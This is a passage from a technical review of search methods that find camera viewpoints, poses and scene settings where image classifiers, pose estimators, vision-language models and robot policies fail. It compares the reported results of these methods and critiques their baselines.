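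The views in ImageNet-V came from searches against ResNet-50, so the test measures how much other classifiers share ResNet-50's failures. Each object's views also come from a single distribution. A classifier could do well on all of them and still fail from the opposite side of the object.

### Several clouds instead of one

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful viewpoints may not form a single cluster. Suppose a classifier fails when the yaw is within 15° of either −90° or +90°. A normal distribution centred at 0° with a standard deviation of 90° has only about 16% of its samples in the two failure regions combined. One centred at +90° with a standard deviation of 10° has about 87% in a single region. The average loss therefore favours covering one region well, and with a small λ the other region goes unreported.

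Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, plotted ResNet-50's loss against yaw and pitch for an object and found several separate regions of harmful viewpoints. Their method, GMVFool, replaces the single normal distribution with a weighted mixture of K normal distributions. It picks a component at random according to the weights, then draws a viewpoint from it. It updates each component's centre, width and weight from the samples, much as ViewFool does. In the invented example, one component could settle at −90° and another at +90°. The samples would then cover both regions, and 87% of them would fail.

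*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extended this work and compared the two methods. The table shows the share of failing samples and, for ResNet-50, the entropy of the distribution.

| Search | ResNet-50: failures | ResNet-50: entropy | Swin-B: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.12% | – | 19.88% |
| ViewFool | 91.50% | −10.14 | 73.85% |
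| GMVFool, K = 1 | 92.13% | −10.17 | 74.02% |
| GMVFool, K = 3 | 89.20% | −3.75 | 72.48% |
| GMVFool, K = 5 | 91.56% | −0.69 | 70.16% |

The mixture kept almost the same failure rate while its entropy rose by about 9.5, which Ruan and colleagues take as evidence that it covers a wider range of harmful viewpoints. But the increase doesn't measure the number of failure regions, since five separate copies of the same distribution have an entropy at most ln 5, or about 1.6, higher than one copy. Most of the increase must therefore come from wider components, unless it comes from how they estimated entropy. Their plots of the learned distributions are more direct evidence, because they show several peaks where ViewFool's show fewer.

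A mixture can still miss a region. If no component samples there, nothing in the update directs one towards it, and two components may settle on the same peak. Ruan and colleagues report that surplus components overlap when an object has few harmful viewpoints, and they describe this as an advantage because the method adapts to the object. But components could also overlap because the search failed to find a second region, and the final distribution would look the same. Testing the model on a coarse grid of yaw and pitch values would help to distinguish the two cases.

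GMVFool takes about 3 minutes per object, compared with 8 hours for ViewFool. Much of the speedup probably comes from GMVFool's use of Instant-NGP, a faster kind of radiance field, since the two methods are otherwise nearly the same.

### Training on the views that failed

Ruan and colleagues developed the mixture as part of a defence called viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT). VIAT trains the classifier on the views the search finds and updates the search as the classifier changes. They built 1,000 three-dimensional objects in 100 ImageNet classes and set aside a tenth for testing.

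Training starts with 50 iterations of GMVFool on the training objects. In each later pass through the data, the program runs ten more iterations on a random selection of objects and leaves the other objects' viewpoint distributions unchanged. It then renders views from these distributions and mixes the views with ordinary photographs at a ratio of 1 to 32.

About half the time, the program draws an object's views from the distribution of another object in the same class. Ruan and colleagues found that different sofas, for example, had very similar harmful viewpoints. A tester could therefore save computation by starting the search on a new sofa from the views that had caused failures on earlier ones.

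The table gives the accuracy of each classifier on views from new searches with the single distribution (ViewFool) and the mixture (GMVFool).

| Extra training pictures | ResNet-50: single | ResNet-50: mixture | ViT-B/16: single | ViT-B/16: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28% | 8.98% | 25.70% | 29.10% |
| Common views | 16.52% | 19.30% | 43.32% | 46.48% |
| Random views | 34.80% | 33.52% | 62.03% | 67.34% |
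| VIAT with one distribution | 55.12% | 58.75% | 79.53% | 82.03% |
| VIAT with a mixture | 59.84% | 59.61% | 82.81% | 83.13% |

Training on views found by search raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 20 to 26 points over training on random views, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed. Using a mixture of distributions to cover several regions, rather than a single distribution, added 1 to 5 points, so most of the benefit came from training on harmful views at all. Ruan and colleagues didn't compare their training method, VIAT, with training on the worst of ten random views, which worked well for rotated photographs and needs no optimisation.

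Alcorn and colleagues found that retraining on bad poses hardly helped with new objects, and suggested that more training objects might help. VIAT used nine per class instead of one, which may partly explain its better results.

The gains were smaller on pictures from other sources. On ImageNet-V, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 28.15% to 38.96%, while training on random views raised it to 32.83%. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, VIAT raised accuracy from 35.92% to 37.39%. On real videos, accuracy rose by less than a point for chairs and by 5.5 points for cameras. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the renders as well as the viewpoints, though photographs also contain difficulties unrelated to camera angle.

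Ruan and colleagues also published ImageNet-V+, a test set of about 100,000 harmful views, and report that VIAT raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on it from 11.80% to 75.49%. This much larger gain calls for more caution because they made the test set from the same 1,000 objects, most of which VIAT had used for training.

They also measured how far a viewpoint can move while the answer is guaranteed to stay the same. The method classifies many randomly shifted views around one viewpoint and chooses the most common label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, a mathematical bound guarantees that the vote won't change within a certain radius. VIAT raised ResNet-50's average radius from 0.105 to 0.150 on the scale of the parameters' ranges, where 0.1 corresponds to about 18° of yaw if nothing else changes. The bound holds with high probability and applies to the vote, not to the classification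 of a single picture. It doesn't rule out failures on the far side of an object.

### Viewpoint attacks on vision-language models

Ruan and colleagues also tested several vision-language models on ImageNet-V+ without further training. The largest version of BLIP-2 labelled 83.76% of ordinary renders correctly, but 57.92% of the harmful views. Accuracy fell from 76.16% to 48.49% for a large version of CLIP, and from 53.36% to 2.51% for a smaller one based on ResNet-50. The search that found the harmful views had targeted ViT-B/16, an ordinary classifier, so the vision-language models share many of its failures.

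The pose search in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, described earlier, used CMA to attack such models. In each of 15 iterations, the program kept the ten most harmful samples, then used the five most natural-looking of those to update the distribution it sampled from. The table compares accuracy on the resulting poses with accuracy on random poses, for naming objects (first two rows) and answering questions (last two rows).

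| Model | Original photographs | Random poses | Samples from the final cloud | Centre of the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 81.0% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 15.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68.6% | 56.3% | 54.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

For naming objects, the centre of the cloud was far more harmful than a random pose, so the search clearly helped. For GPT-4o's answers, random poses alone account for 19 of the 25 points lost. The search mattered more for its caption scores. On one collection of pictures, the score GPT-4 gave the captions fell from 24.9 out of 30 to 20.9 with random poses and to 14.6 at the centre. The fall to 14.6 is a 41% decline, so the decline of nearly 50% that Ruan and colleagues report for GPT-4o depends on the measure used.

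The original photographs are an imperfect baseline because the rebuilt pictures may contain faults. Rebuilding each object in its original pose would have separated the effect of these faults from that of the pose.

Ruan and colleagues filmed 12 real objects in the poses that the search had found. OpenCLIP labelled none of the generated pictures correctly, but it was right on 51.3% of the 3,807 video frames and on all the photographs of the objects in ordinary poses. So the poses cause real failures, but only about half as often as the generated pictures suggest. Ruan and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the camera and in the kind of picture.

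Ruan and colleagues also published a test of 215 difficult pictures, some generated and some photographed. Most of the 13 models they tried scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30.0%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores describe the field in 2024. They mention driving and robotics as reasons for concern, but their tests cover naming, captioning and answering questions. A robot that moves its camera sees an object from many angles and could correct a mistake made from one of them, unless the failure region is so wide that the next few views fail as well.

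## Searching the whole parameter space

Shu and colleagues built one version of their examiner with reinforcement learning and another with Bayesian optimisation. Unlike an evolution strategy, neither starts from a centre. Both found scenes that confused the classifiers, but evidence that a global search finds more than other searches has to come from later work.

### Nine numbers for each scene

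Shu and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 on Blender renders of ShapeNet objects in 55 categories. Twelve numbers described the light and the camera. The program drew the three for the sun's direction at random and then kept them fixed. The examiner controlled the other nine: the sun's brightness, the brightness, distance and position of a lamp, and the distance, position and angle of the camera. The camera could view the object from directly above, directly below or anywhere between.

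The training pictures used random values of all 12 numbers, so the examiner searched the same range of scenes that the networks had trained on. For each category, it examined the object that the classifier had recognised with the highest confidence and tried to lower the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.

### Choosing the parameters in turn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and adjusts itself so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Here the action is choosing a scene, and the reward is minus the probability the vision model gives the true label.

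The examiner gives each parameter 100 evenly spaced settings. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of its earlier choices, assigns a probability to every setting of the first parameter and draws one. It takes that setting as input when it draws the second parameter, and so on until the scene is complete. The probability of a whole scene s is therefore

P(s) = P(s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁) · … · P(s₉ | s₁, …, s₈)

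Because each choice can depend on the earlier ones, the network can learn to pair dim light with views from below but not with views from other angles.

After rendering a batch of B scenes with rewards R₁ to R_B, the program changes the network's weights in the direction

(1/B) · Σ R_b · ∇log P(s_b)

This is a policy gradient. It uses the same identity as ViewFool's update and also needs no gradient from the renderer or the classifier.

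Suppose the only parameter is the light, which can be dim or bright, and the network starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. It draws two dim scenes, in which the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.8, and two bright ones, in which it gives 0.2. The rewards are −0.8 for each dim scene and −0.2 for each bright one. With a step size of 1, the update adds 0.15 to the network's score for "bright" and subtracts 0.15 from its score for "dim". The probability of a bright scene rises from 0.5 to about 0.57.

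An untrained network draws from the whole range almost uniformly, which makes the search global. Later draws concentrate on scenes that have scored well. The formula has no term that rewards variety, as ViewFool's entropy term does, so the examiner can end up drawing almost the same scene every time.

### Choosing where to look next

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the loss from the scenes rendered so far. Shu and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which predicts the loss at an untested scene mainly from the results at similar scenes. It gives each prediction a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is large where there are no results nearby. The examiner then renders the scene with the highest upper confidence bound,

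a(s) = μ(s) + β · σ(s)

where β sets how much it values uncertainty.

Suppose the examiner has rendered several views from above. For a view from 70°, the model predicts a loss of 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a view from −60°, far from any render, it predicts 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If β is 2, the bounds are 0.52 and 0.65, so the examiner tries the view from below. If β is 0.5, the bounds are 0.445 and 0.35, so the examiner stays near the views it has already rendered.

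This can work with few renders, but each new result slows the calculation. In the reinforcement-learning version, the amount of computation per step stays the same.

### What the examiners found

The table gives the average probability of the true label over the 55 objects.

| Network | Examiner | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 63.98% | 65.91% | 18.92% | 2.27% |
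| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.05% | 43.58% | 29.98% | 25.43% |
| ResNet-34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.03% | 68.58% | 38.86% | 13.13% |
| ResNet-34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.19% | 54.89% | 48.07% | 45.55% |

After 100 steps, Bayesian optimisation had lowered the probability by 9 to 16 points, while reinforcement learning had barely lowered it. By 500 steps, reinforcement learning was far ahead.

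But a step may not mean the same thing for both methods. Bayesian optimisation renders one scene per step, whereas the recurrent network learned from batches of 32. If the 500 steps were single renders, the network would have had only about 15 updates. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001, each weight could then have moved by only about 0.015, which is hardly enough to turn uniform draws into concentrated ones. More probably, each step used a full batch. In that case, reinforcement learning rendered 16,000 scenes per object, compared with 500 for Bayesian optimisation, and its first 3,200 achieved nothing.

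The scores also come from the last step of each search, although Shu and colleagues define their goal as finding the highest loss in S. Bayesian optimisation may spend its last step on a scene it knows little about, so its score of 45.55% probably understates the failures it had found by then. For reinforcement learning, a final score of 2.27% means that the network had settled on scenes that AlexNet nearly always gets wrong, which is more informative than a single failure.

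Some of those scenes may be unfair tests of the model because a person might confuse the objects too. Barrels and bowls were among the easiest objects to attack because both look like plain round shapes from below. Aeroplanes, which have distinctive features from every side, were harder to attack.

### A planted weakness and the missing baselines

To check that the examiner finds real weaknesses, Shu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 only on views within 30° of the horizontal. They then ran the reinforcement-learning examiner on a can for 250 steps and plotted 100 of its scenes and 100 random ones. The misclassified scenes included two large groups, one seen from above and one from below, which were the weaknesses the restricted training was meant to create.

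Random search would also have passed this test. The training pictures left out two-thirds of the elevations the examiner could use (−90° to 90°), so a single random draw lands in the planted weakness 67% of the time. A 5° gap would have been a harder test.

The same question applies to the main results. If an object failed in only 1% of allowed scenes, 500 random draws would still include a failure 99% of the time. The networks gave the true label an average probability of only 60% to 69% before any search, so many objects probably failed in more than 1% of scenes. Shu and colleagues report neither the worst of 500 random draws nor the worst of 16,000.

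They could also have run a gradient attack. Finite differences over nine parameters take 18 renders per step, so 16,000 renders would have been enough for 44 descents of 20 steps each, all from random starts. Without these comparisons, the paper supports global search mainly by argument. Its results show that global search can work, but not whether local search would have missed the same failures.

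Another experiment has a similar gap. After 200 reinforcement-learning steps, ResNet-34 scored 18.92% when trained on one picture per object and 63.81% when trained on ten. The paper doesn't give the pre-search scores of the networks trained on less data, which may simply have been worse on every kind of scene.

### Faces made to order

In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) compared a policy-gradient search with random methods. They generated two pictures of the same artificial person, one from the front and one from another angle, and tested whether a network matched the faces. Thirty parameters set the shape of the face, 30 its skin and colouring, and two the angle of the head.

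They ran the policy search 100 times for up to 200 iterations each. They also ran 100 local random searches and drew 1,000 faces from a uniform distribution and 1,000 from a normal distribution. The table shows how often a single draw failed and how often a whole run found a failure. ArcFace and CosFace are training methods for face recognition.

| Network | Uniform draws | Normal draws | Local random runs | Policy runs |
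|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ArcFace | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, CosFace | 0.1% | 0.4% | 14% | 43% |
| SE-ResNet-50, ArcFace | 0.2% | 2.3% | 27% | 66% |
| MobileNet, ArcFace | 0% | 0.2% | 4% | 42% |

A run has many more chances to find a failure than a draw, so the columns aren't directly comparable. For the network in the first row, Ruiz and colleagues report that the policy search found its 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, or one in about 247. They call this 400% more efficient than random sampling, because uniform sampling found one failure in 1,000 draws. But the draws from a normal distribution found seven in 1,000, or one in about 143, which is a higher rate than the policy search achieved.

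At that rate, 126 draws from the normal distribution (the average length of a policy run) would find a failure about 59% of the time, compared with 51% for the policy. For the network in the third row, about 47 draws would match the policy's 66%. These estimates are based on small counts. The normal distribution was also so wide that about a third of its values for each parameter would fall outside the allowed range. The program may have moved these values to the nearest limit, in which case the sampler tested many extreme faces. Otherwise, the sampler had a larger space to search.

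Extreme faces matter because the policy search often got stuck at the limits of the range, a weakness that Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge. The design of their policy helps to explain this. It samples from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of about 0.22, whereas the recurrent network by Shu and colleagues begins with the whole range. Most parameters range over about 4 units, and only the centre of the policy's distribution moves. The search is therefore local, although it uses reinforcement learning and no gradient from the classifier.

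Ruiz and colleagues also deliberately created a weakness by removing from the training set photographs of faces turned far to one side. The network then did worse on artificial faces turned to that side than a network trained on all the photographs. This shows that the simulator can reveal a weakness caused by real training data. It is little evidence about the search, because they found the difference by sweeping through the angles.

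### Searching for views that the model gets right

Searching for scenes that the model gets right is the same problem with the sign of the objective reversed. When Shu and colleagues reversed it for a piano, their examiner found a view that the classifier labelled correctly with 100% confidence. *MAPS* (2026) reports ten runs of an evolution strategy for each of 2,618 objects. For all but five objects, the search found a view that at least one of three classifiers recognised.

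*Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Park and Park, 2026) used such a search to compare gradient ascent with an evolution strategy. The models in the paper take an object or a room as a set of points in space, and do badly when it is rotated away from its usual orientation. Park and Park searched over three rotation parameters for the orientation in which the model was most confident, and gave both methods the same number of queries.

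| Task | No search | Gradient ascent | Evolution strategy | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of objects | 0.351 | 0.500 | 0.606 | 0.845 |
| Contents of rooms | 0.338 | 0.440 | 0.523 | 0.752 |
| Naming objects | 0.128 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.861 |

The first two rows give the overlap between predicted and true regions, and the last gives accuracy. "Best rotation" is the result when the search has access to the correct answers. Gradient search recovered only two percentage points on object naming, while the evolution strategy recovered 23.

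Rotating points needs no renderer, so missing gradients at outlines, a common explanation, can't account for the difference here. Park and Park attribute the difference to local optima. The evolution strategy also had two restarts, which could account for part of its lead if gradient ascent had only one start. The evolution strategy still fell well short of the best rotation, partly because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

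### Random search as a baseline

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared random search with Bayesian optimisation on a fixed list of 12,016 starting conditions. Each search could test 64 of them. The system tested was a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block.

Random search found a severe failure in 10.9% of runs, which implies that only about 22 of the 12,016 conditions were that bad. Bayesian optimisation with an upper confidence bound, the rule that Shu and colleagues used, succeeded in 40.6% of runs. The method by Shi and colleagues adds local moves, which take the worst conditions found so far and replace one parameter at a time with any other allowed value. This raised the success rate to 54.7%, but with 64 runs per method, the gain over plain Bayesian optimisation could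 be chance (p = 0.061). Shi and colleagues also report that standard search can do better when there are few parameters or when they are all of the same kind.

So a learned global search can clearly beat random draws when failures are rare. Two other studies report the same for models that take images as input. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) tests a robot's ability to find parts of a laptop in images, and compares changes chosen by a search with random changes to those images. For one model, 26.3% of the search's images caused a failure, compared with 9.9% of the random ones. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), a search through simulated car interiors raised the failure rate up to tenfold for questions and fivefold for captions. These rates count every failing image, so a search could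 achieve them by producing many versions of one failure.

### Growing a failure into a region

A single failing scene doesn't show how far the failure extends. Ruiz and colleagues measured this by laying a grid over the parameters and testing the failing point's neighbours, two for each parameter. Whenever a neighbour also fails, the method tests that point's neighbours too, spreading like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program. It stops when the model answers correctly at every point bordering the failing region.

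In the earlier example, the model is wrong at elevations between 30° and 45° and below −55°. If the search has found a failure at 40° and the grid has a spacing of 5°, the method also adds 30°, 35° and 45°. It then tests 25° and 50°, where the model is right, and stops. It has measured this region well but will never find the one below −55°. As with grid search, the computation needed rises quickly with the number of parameters, and Ruiz and colleagues used the method with only two.

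In *PoseExaminer*, Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille (2023) tested models that estimate a person's 3D pose from a picture. They needed a more efficient method because they searched over 63 joint angles of the human body. They counted an average error above 90 millimetres as a failure.

They ran 320 local searches at once, which they call agents. Each agent started from a different random pose and moved a small cloud of samples by policy gradient. To keep the poses realistic, the agents searched over 32 numbers that a network trained on real poses turns into joint angles. Each agent also earned a bonus for its distance from the others, so that they would spread out.

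Once an agent had found a failure, it grew a box around it. At each step the program picked a joint and sampled poses just beyond the current edge of the box. It moved the edge outwards only if every sample failed and the pose was physically possible. The step, in radians, was

min(0.001 · (e − 90) + 0.005, 0.05)

where e is the smallest error among the samples. If that error is 110 millimetres, the edge moves by 0.025 radians, or about 1.4°. The steps shrink as the box approaches poses that the model gets right.

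| Model | Agents that found a failure | Size of the box (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| HMR | 97.5% | 8.521 |
| SPIN | 95.0% | 5.417 |
| HMR-EFT | 84.1% | 4.675 |
| PARE | 75.3% | 3.948 |

The size is the length of the box's diagonal. If a box of the size given for PARE, 3.948 radians, were equally wide in all 63 angles, each angle could vary by about 28°. Liu and colleagues drew 200 poses from each box, and about 99% of them were failures.

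They compared their search with random sampling only as a source of training pictures. Retraining PARE on randomly chosen poses lowered the agents' success rate from 75.3% to 69.5%, and retraining on poses from the boxes lowered it to 48.4%. Average error on photographs of dancers fell from 99 millimetres to 95 with the random poses and 87 with poses from the boxes. Failing poses are therefore better training material, but the comparison does not show how many random draws it would have taken to find a failure.

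### One worst case or many

For PARE, 241 of the 320 agents found a failure. Several of their boxes may overlap or lie in different parts of one large region, so the agents may have found fewer than 241 separate failure regions. A box also doesn't show the full extent of a region that isn't box-shaped.

The number of starts gives some assurance about coverage. If a failure region's basin fills 1% of the space, the chance that all 320 uniform random starts miss it is about 4%. For a basin that fills 0.1%, the chance is 73%. The bonus for distance could improve coverage by moving agents apart, but its weight was only 0.2 per unit of distance, so coverage probably came mostly from the random starts.

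Nothing makes a search for the single worst case spread out. In the elevation example, if the loss were highest from below, the search would return that view and the tester would miss the failures between 30° and 45°. Liu and colleagues had this problem when they searched over the pose and the direction of the whole body together. The agents quickly turned the person upside down with their back to the camera, before learning much about the pose, so the program had to limit the rotation. When the agents searched over body shape alone, they all ended at either very thin or very heavy bodies. Using many starts helped here, because a single search would have reported only one of the two.

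The reinforcement-learning examiner may narrow its search in the same way. When Shu and colleagues changed the order in which it picked the parameters, both versions ended with the same kinds of failing lamp scenes. The result therefore didn't depend on the order, but the second run also found no new kinds of failure.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) builds variety into the objective. It tests models that control robots and sorts the test scenes into cells by how the model represents them internally. The score is the sum of the highest failure rate in each cell. Suppose two scenes in one cell have failure rates of 0.9 and 0.8, and a scene in another has 0.6. The score is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, and the scene with 0.8 adds nothing. An evolution strategy proposes new scenes and favours those that improve on the results in their cell,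 so a failure in an empty cell raises the score more than another copy of a known failure. The number of failures still depends on cell size, since smaller cells would count the same region several times.

### Beyond a fixed list of parameters

Each search described so far can vary only the scene properties that the tester has defined as numerical parameters. None of the examiner's nine parameters controls snow, so it could never find that a model misses stop signs covered in snow. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues found that failure in a commercial object detector using AdaVision, a tool that searches five billion pictures from the web (*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, 2022).

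A user types a topic, such as "stop sign". CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as directions in the same space, finds the pictures closest to the words. The user marks which of them the tested model gets wrong. AdaVision then averages up to three of the marked pictures, with random weights, into one direction q_i and combines it with the direction of the topic, q_t:

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] · q_i + [sin(λα) / sin α] · q_t

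α is the angle between the two directions, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the two directions are 60° apart and λ is 0.5, the new direction lies 30° from each. The tool fetches the pictures nearest to the new direction, and the user then marks those. The method uses no gradient, but it is still a local search because in each round the tool searches near the failures already found.

To search further from its starting point, AdaVision prompts the language model GPT-3 for new topics, such as conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see. The prompt includes the topics that have produced many failures so far, and the user chooses which suggestions to try. A suggestion can lead to pictures that have little in common with the earlier ones.

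Gao and colleagues tested the local part separately on 12 topics and found that it collected more failures than a search by topic name alone. They then asked 40 people to test models with and without the adaptive features. People found nearly twice as many failures with the features, and 12 of the 40 found at least two distinct kinds of failure, while one person did so without them. But both the local search and GPT-3's suggestions were switched off together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the jumps to new topics contributed.

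The failures also recurred on new pictures. A large ImageNet classifier got 28.47% of new pictures from AdaVision's topics wrong, compared with about 8% for topics from Domino, a program that groups a model's errors automatically. Retraining the classifier on 600 of AdaVision's pictures raised its accuracy on the topics from 72.6% to 91.2%, while retraining it on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects raised it to 82.5%.

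In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that make image generators fail. A language model lists words that could continue a prompt, and a gradient search picks among them. One prompt they found was "a photo of a cat tracking bears", for which 96% of the pictures contained no cat.

These methods don't have a defined range to search. With nine parameters, a tester can calculate how finely 500 random scenes cover S, but AdaVision's users can't calculate what share of possible topics they have tried. They will also miss failures on any topic that neither they nor GPT-3 suggests. Photographs also differ in many ways at once. If a detector misses a snowy stop sign, the cause could be the snow, the poor light or an odd camera angle. A renderer could vary each of these separately.

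## Gradient steps inside a global sampler

A search can follow a gradient and still cover the whole range of scenes. Alcorn and colleagues partly achieved this by starting each descent from the best of 300 random poses. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, used the gradient inside a global sampler, a program that draws scenes from a chosen probability distribution. RADIUM predicts failures of simulated robots, some of which steer by camera, and then repairs their policies, the programs that turn observations into actions.

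### From the worst case to a sample of failures

Each simulated run in a scene s has a cost J(s), and the run counts as a failure if the cost reaches a threshold J*. Instead of looking for the scene with the highest cost, RADIUM draws scenes with probability

p(s) ∝ p₀(s) · exp(−[J* − J(s)]₊)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and p₀, the prior, describes how likely each scene is before any test. In the simplest version, [·]₊ turns negative numbers into zero. A failing scene then keeps all its prior weight, while a scene whose cost is 3 below the threshold keeps e⁻³, or about 5%, of it. In the experiments, Dawson and colleagues use a smoother function that gives even the most severe failure at most 2.7 times the weight of one exactly at the threshold, so the sample consists mostly of likely failures rather than extreme ones.

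The rarer failures are, the smaller their share of the sample. Suppose every harmless scene has a cost 5 below the threshold. If the policy fails in 1% of scenes, failures make up 60% of the sample. If it fails in one scene in 10,000, they make up 1.5%.

### One noisy step

To draw from this distribution, RADIUM builds a chain of scenes. From the current scene s it proposes

s′ = s + ε·∇log p(s) + noise

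where the noise is normal with variance 2ε in each parameter. The gradient part moves towards scenes with more weight, which usually means closer to failure. The program then accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, [p(s′)·q(s | s′)] / [p(s)·q(s′ | s)])

where q(s′ | s) is the probability density of proposing s′ from s. If it rejects the proposal, the chain stays at s for another step. This is the Metropolis–Hastings test, and the whole procedure is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA. Without the test, every step would add a small error to the distribution, as *Nonconvex sampling with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (2019) explains.

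The earlier bus example shows how the test can accept a move in the wrong direction. The bus has a harmless dip at 30° and a failure between 198° and 222°. Suppose the cost is −50 times the margin, the threshold is 0 and all angles are equally likely. The chain is at 25°, where the margin is 0.51, and ε is 50, so the noise has a standard deviation of 10°. The gradient part moves the camera 5° towards the dip. If the noise adds another 10°, the proposal is 40°, past the dip, where the margin is 0.52.

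The move multiplies the weight by e^(−50 × 0.01), or 0.61. From 40°, the gradient part would move the camera 5° back, so returning to 25° would also take 10° of noise, and the two q terms cancel. The program therefore accepts the move 61% of the time, even though the model handles the new view slightly better. Plain descent would have settled at 30°.

The test also guards against bad gradients. If an error at an outline made the slope at 25° ten times too steep, the gradient part of the step would be 50° and the proposal would be 85°. A step from 85° would almost never lead back to 25°, so the program would accept the move only about 3 times in a billion. An ordinary gradient attack would have made the move. But the sampler may keep proposing similar bad steps, and each one takes a render.

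### Robots with and without a camera

RADIUM keeps a small population of failing scenes and a population of policies. In each round it samples policies that do better on the current failures, then samples new failures for those policies, because a repaired policy may fail in different scenes.

Dawson and colleagues tested it on three kinds of problem without a camera: a group of robots searching for others that are hiding, drones staying in contact in an unknown wind, and a power grid coping with broken lines. The problems with a camera were overtaking on a highway, crossing an intersection, flying a drone between obstacles and grasping an object. The scene parameters in these problems included the actions of other vehicles and the positions of obstacles.

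Dawson and colleagues ran RADIUM with MALA and with a gradient-free version whose proposals are noise alone. One baseline alternated between ordinary gradient ascent on the failures and gradient descent on the policy. Another, used on the problems without a camera, trained the policy on a fixed set of random scenes. The gradient-free baseline, Learning to Collide, searched for failures with a policy gradient. All methods except the fixed-scene baseline had the same number of simulated runs. The team then measured how often each repaired policy failed in 1,000 random scenes and averaged the results over four repetitions.

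On tasks without a camera, all the gradient methods ended with lower failure rates than the gradient-free ones, and RADIUM did best in each group. On tasks with a camera, ordinary gradient ascent did no better than Learning to Collide. Dawson and colleagues suggest that occlusion, where one object hides another, may have made the renderer's gradients poor. Both versions of RADIUM still achieved low failure rates, and the gradient version did better on some tasks. Dawson and colleagues credit the acceptance test, which can reject large steps caused by bad gradients.

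They did not test that explanation directly. Running MALA without the acceptance test would have shown how much the test contributed. The two versions of RADIUM also differed in that only the gradient version ended with "quenching", a last phase that follows the gradient without the noise or the acceptance test.

The equal budgets also hide a difference in computing time.

| Task | Scene parameters | Time per run | Time with gradient | Ratio |
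|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 20 | 0.70 s | 1.72 s | 2.5 |
| Intersection | 30 | 2.22 s | 6.65 s | 3.0 |
| Drone, fixed obstacles | 12 | 0.39 s | 1.77 s | 4.5 |
| Grasping | 4 | 0.0045 s | 0.0049 s | 1.1 |

Computing one drone gradient takes 4.5 times as long as a single run, whereas finite differences would need 24 runs. But the gradient-free version could have tried more than four times as many drone scenes in the same time, and its results might then have matched or beaten the gradient version's.

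### Finding failures and repairing policies

The failure rate after repair measures the search for failures only indirectly, because a better policy may come from more useful failures or from a better way of changing the policy. RADIUM uses gradients for both. On the camera tasks, the policies have between 64,000 and 266,000 parameters, while the scenes have between 4 and 30. By the square-root rule from the discussion of pixel attacks, a gradient helps far more in a space with more parameters, so some of RADIUM's advantage on those tasks may come from the repair.

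*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) tests an earlier version of the method and gives more direct evidence about finding failures, though without a camera. It compares the failures that each method predicted for its final design with the results of 100,000 random tests. On the drone and power-grid problems, the repair appeared to remove every failure that gradient ascent had predicted, but the random tests found many that remained. The same happened with training on random scenes. On the hiding problem, gradient ascent found useful failures.

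Gradient ascent had as many random starts as the sampler had chains, so multiple starts alone were not enough. The sampler predicted the worst cases accurately both with and without gradients. Switching from gradient ascent to sampling therefore seems to have mattered more for finding failures than using gradients did. The comparison is imperfect because each method searched for failures in its own design.

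The random tests also found the failures that gradient ascent had missed, but they used far more simulations than the sampler, whose failure chains on the drone problem took only about 1,250 steps in total. Dawson and Fan don't report what 1,250 random scenes would have found.

They did find that the gradient sampler usually needed fewer iterations, at best about half as many. But they put the running time at two to three times as long, which would cancel that gain. Later timings for the same kinds of problem are more favourable, at 1.1 to 2.4 times as long.

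Dawson and colleagues also tested a repaired policy on a real one-tenth-scale car with a depth camera. In simulation, the original policy failed in 4.4% of random scenes and the repaired one in 0.6%. On the real car, failures fell from 5 in 20 trials to 1 in 20. They call this a fivefold improvement, but with 20 trials each, two equally safe policies would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time.

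The original policy had a failure rate of 4.4%, so 67 random scenes give a 95% chance of at least one failure, and finding one hardly required a special search. For the repaired policy, the same chance takes about 500 scenes, so a good search becomes more useful as the policy improves.

### What sampling guarantees in the long run

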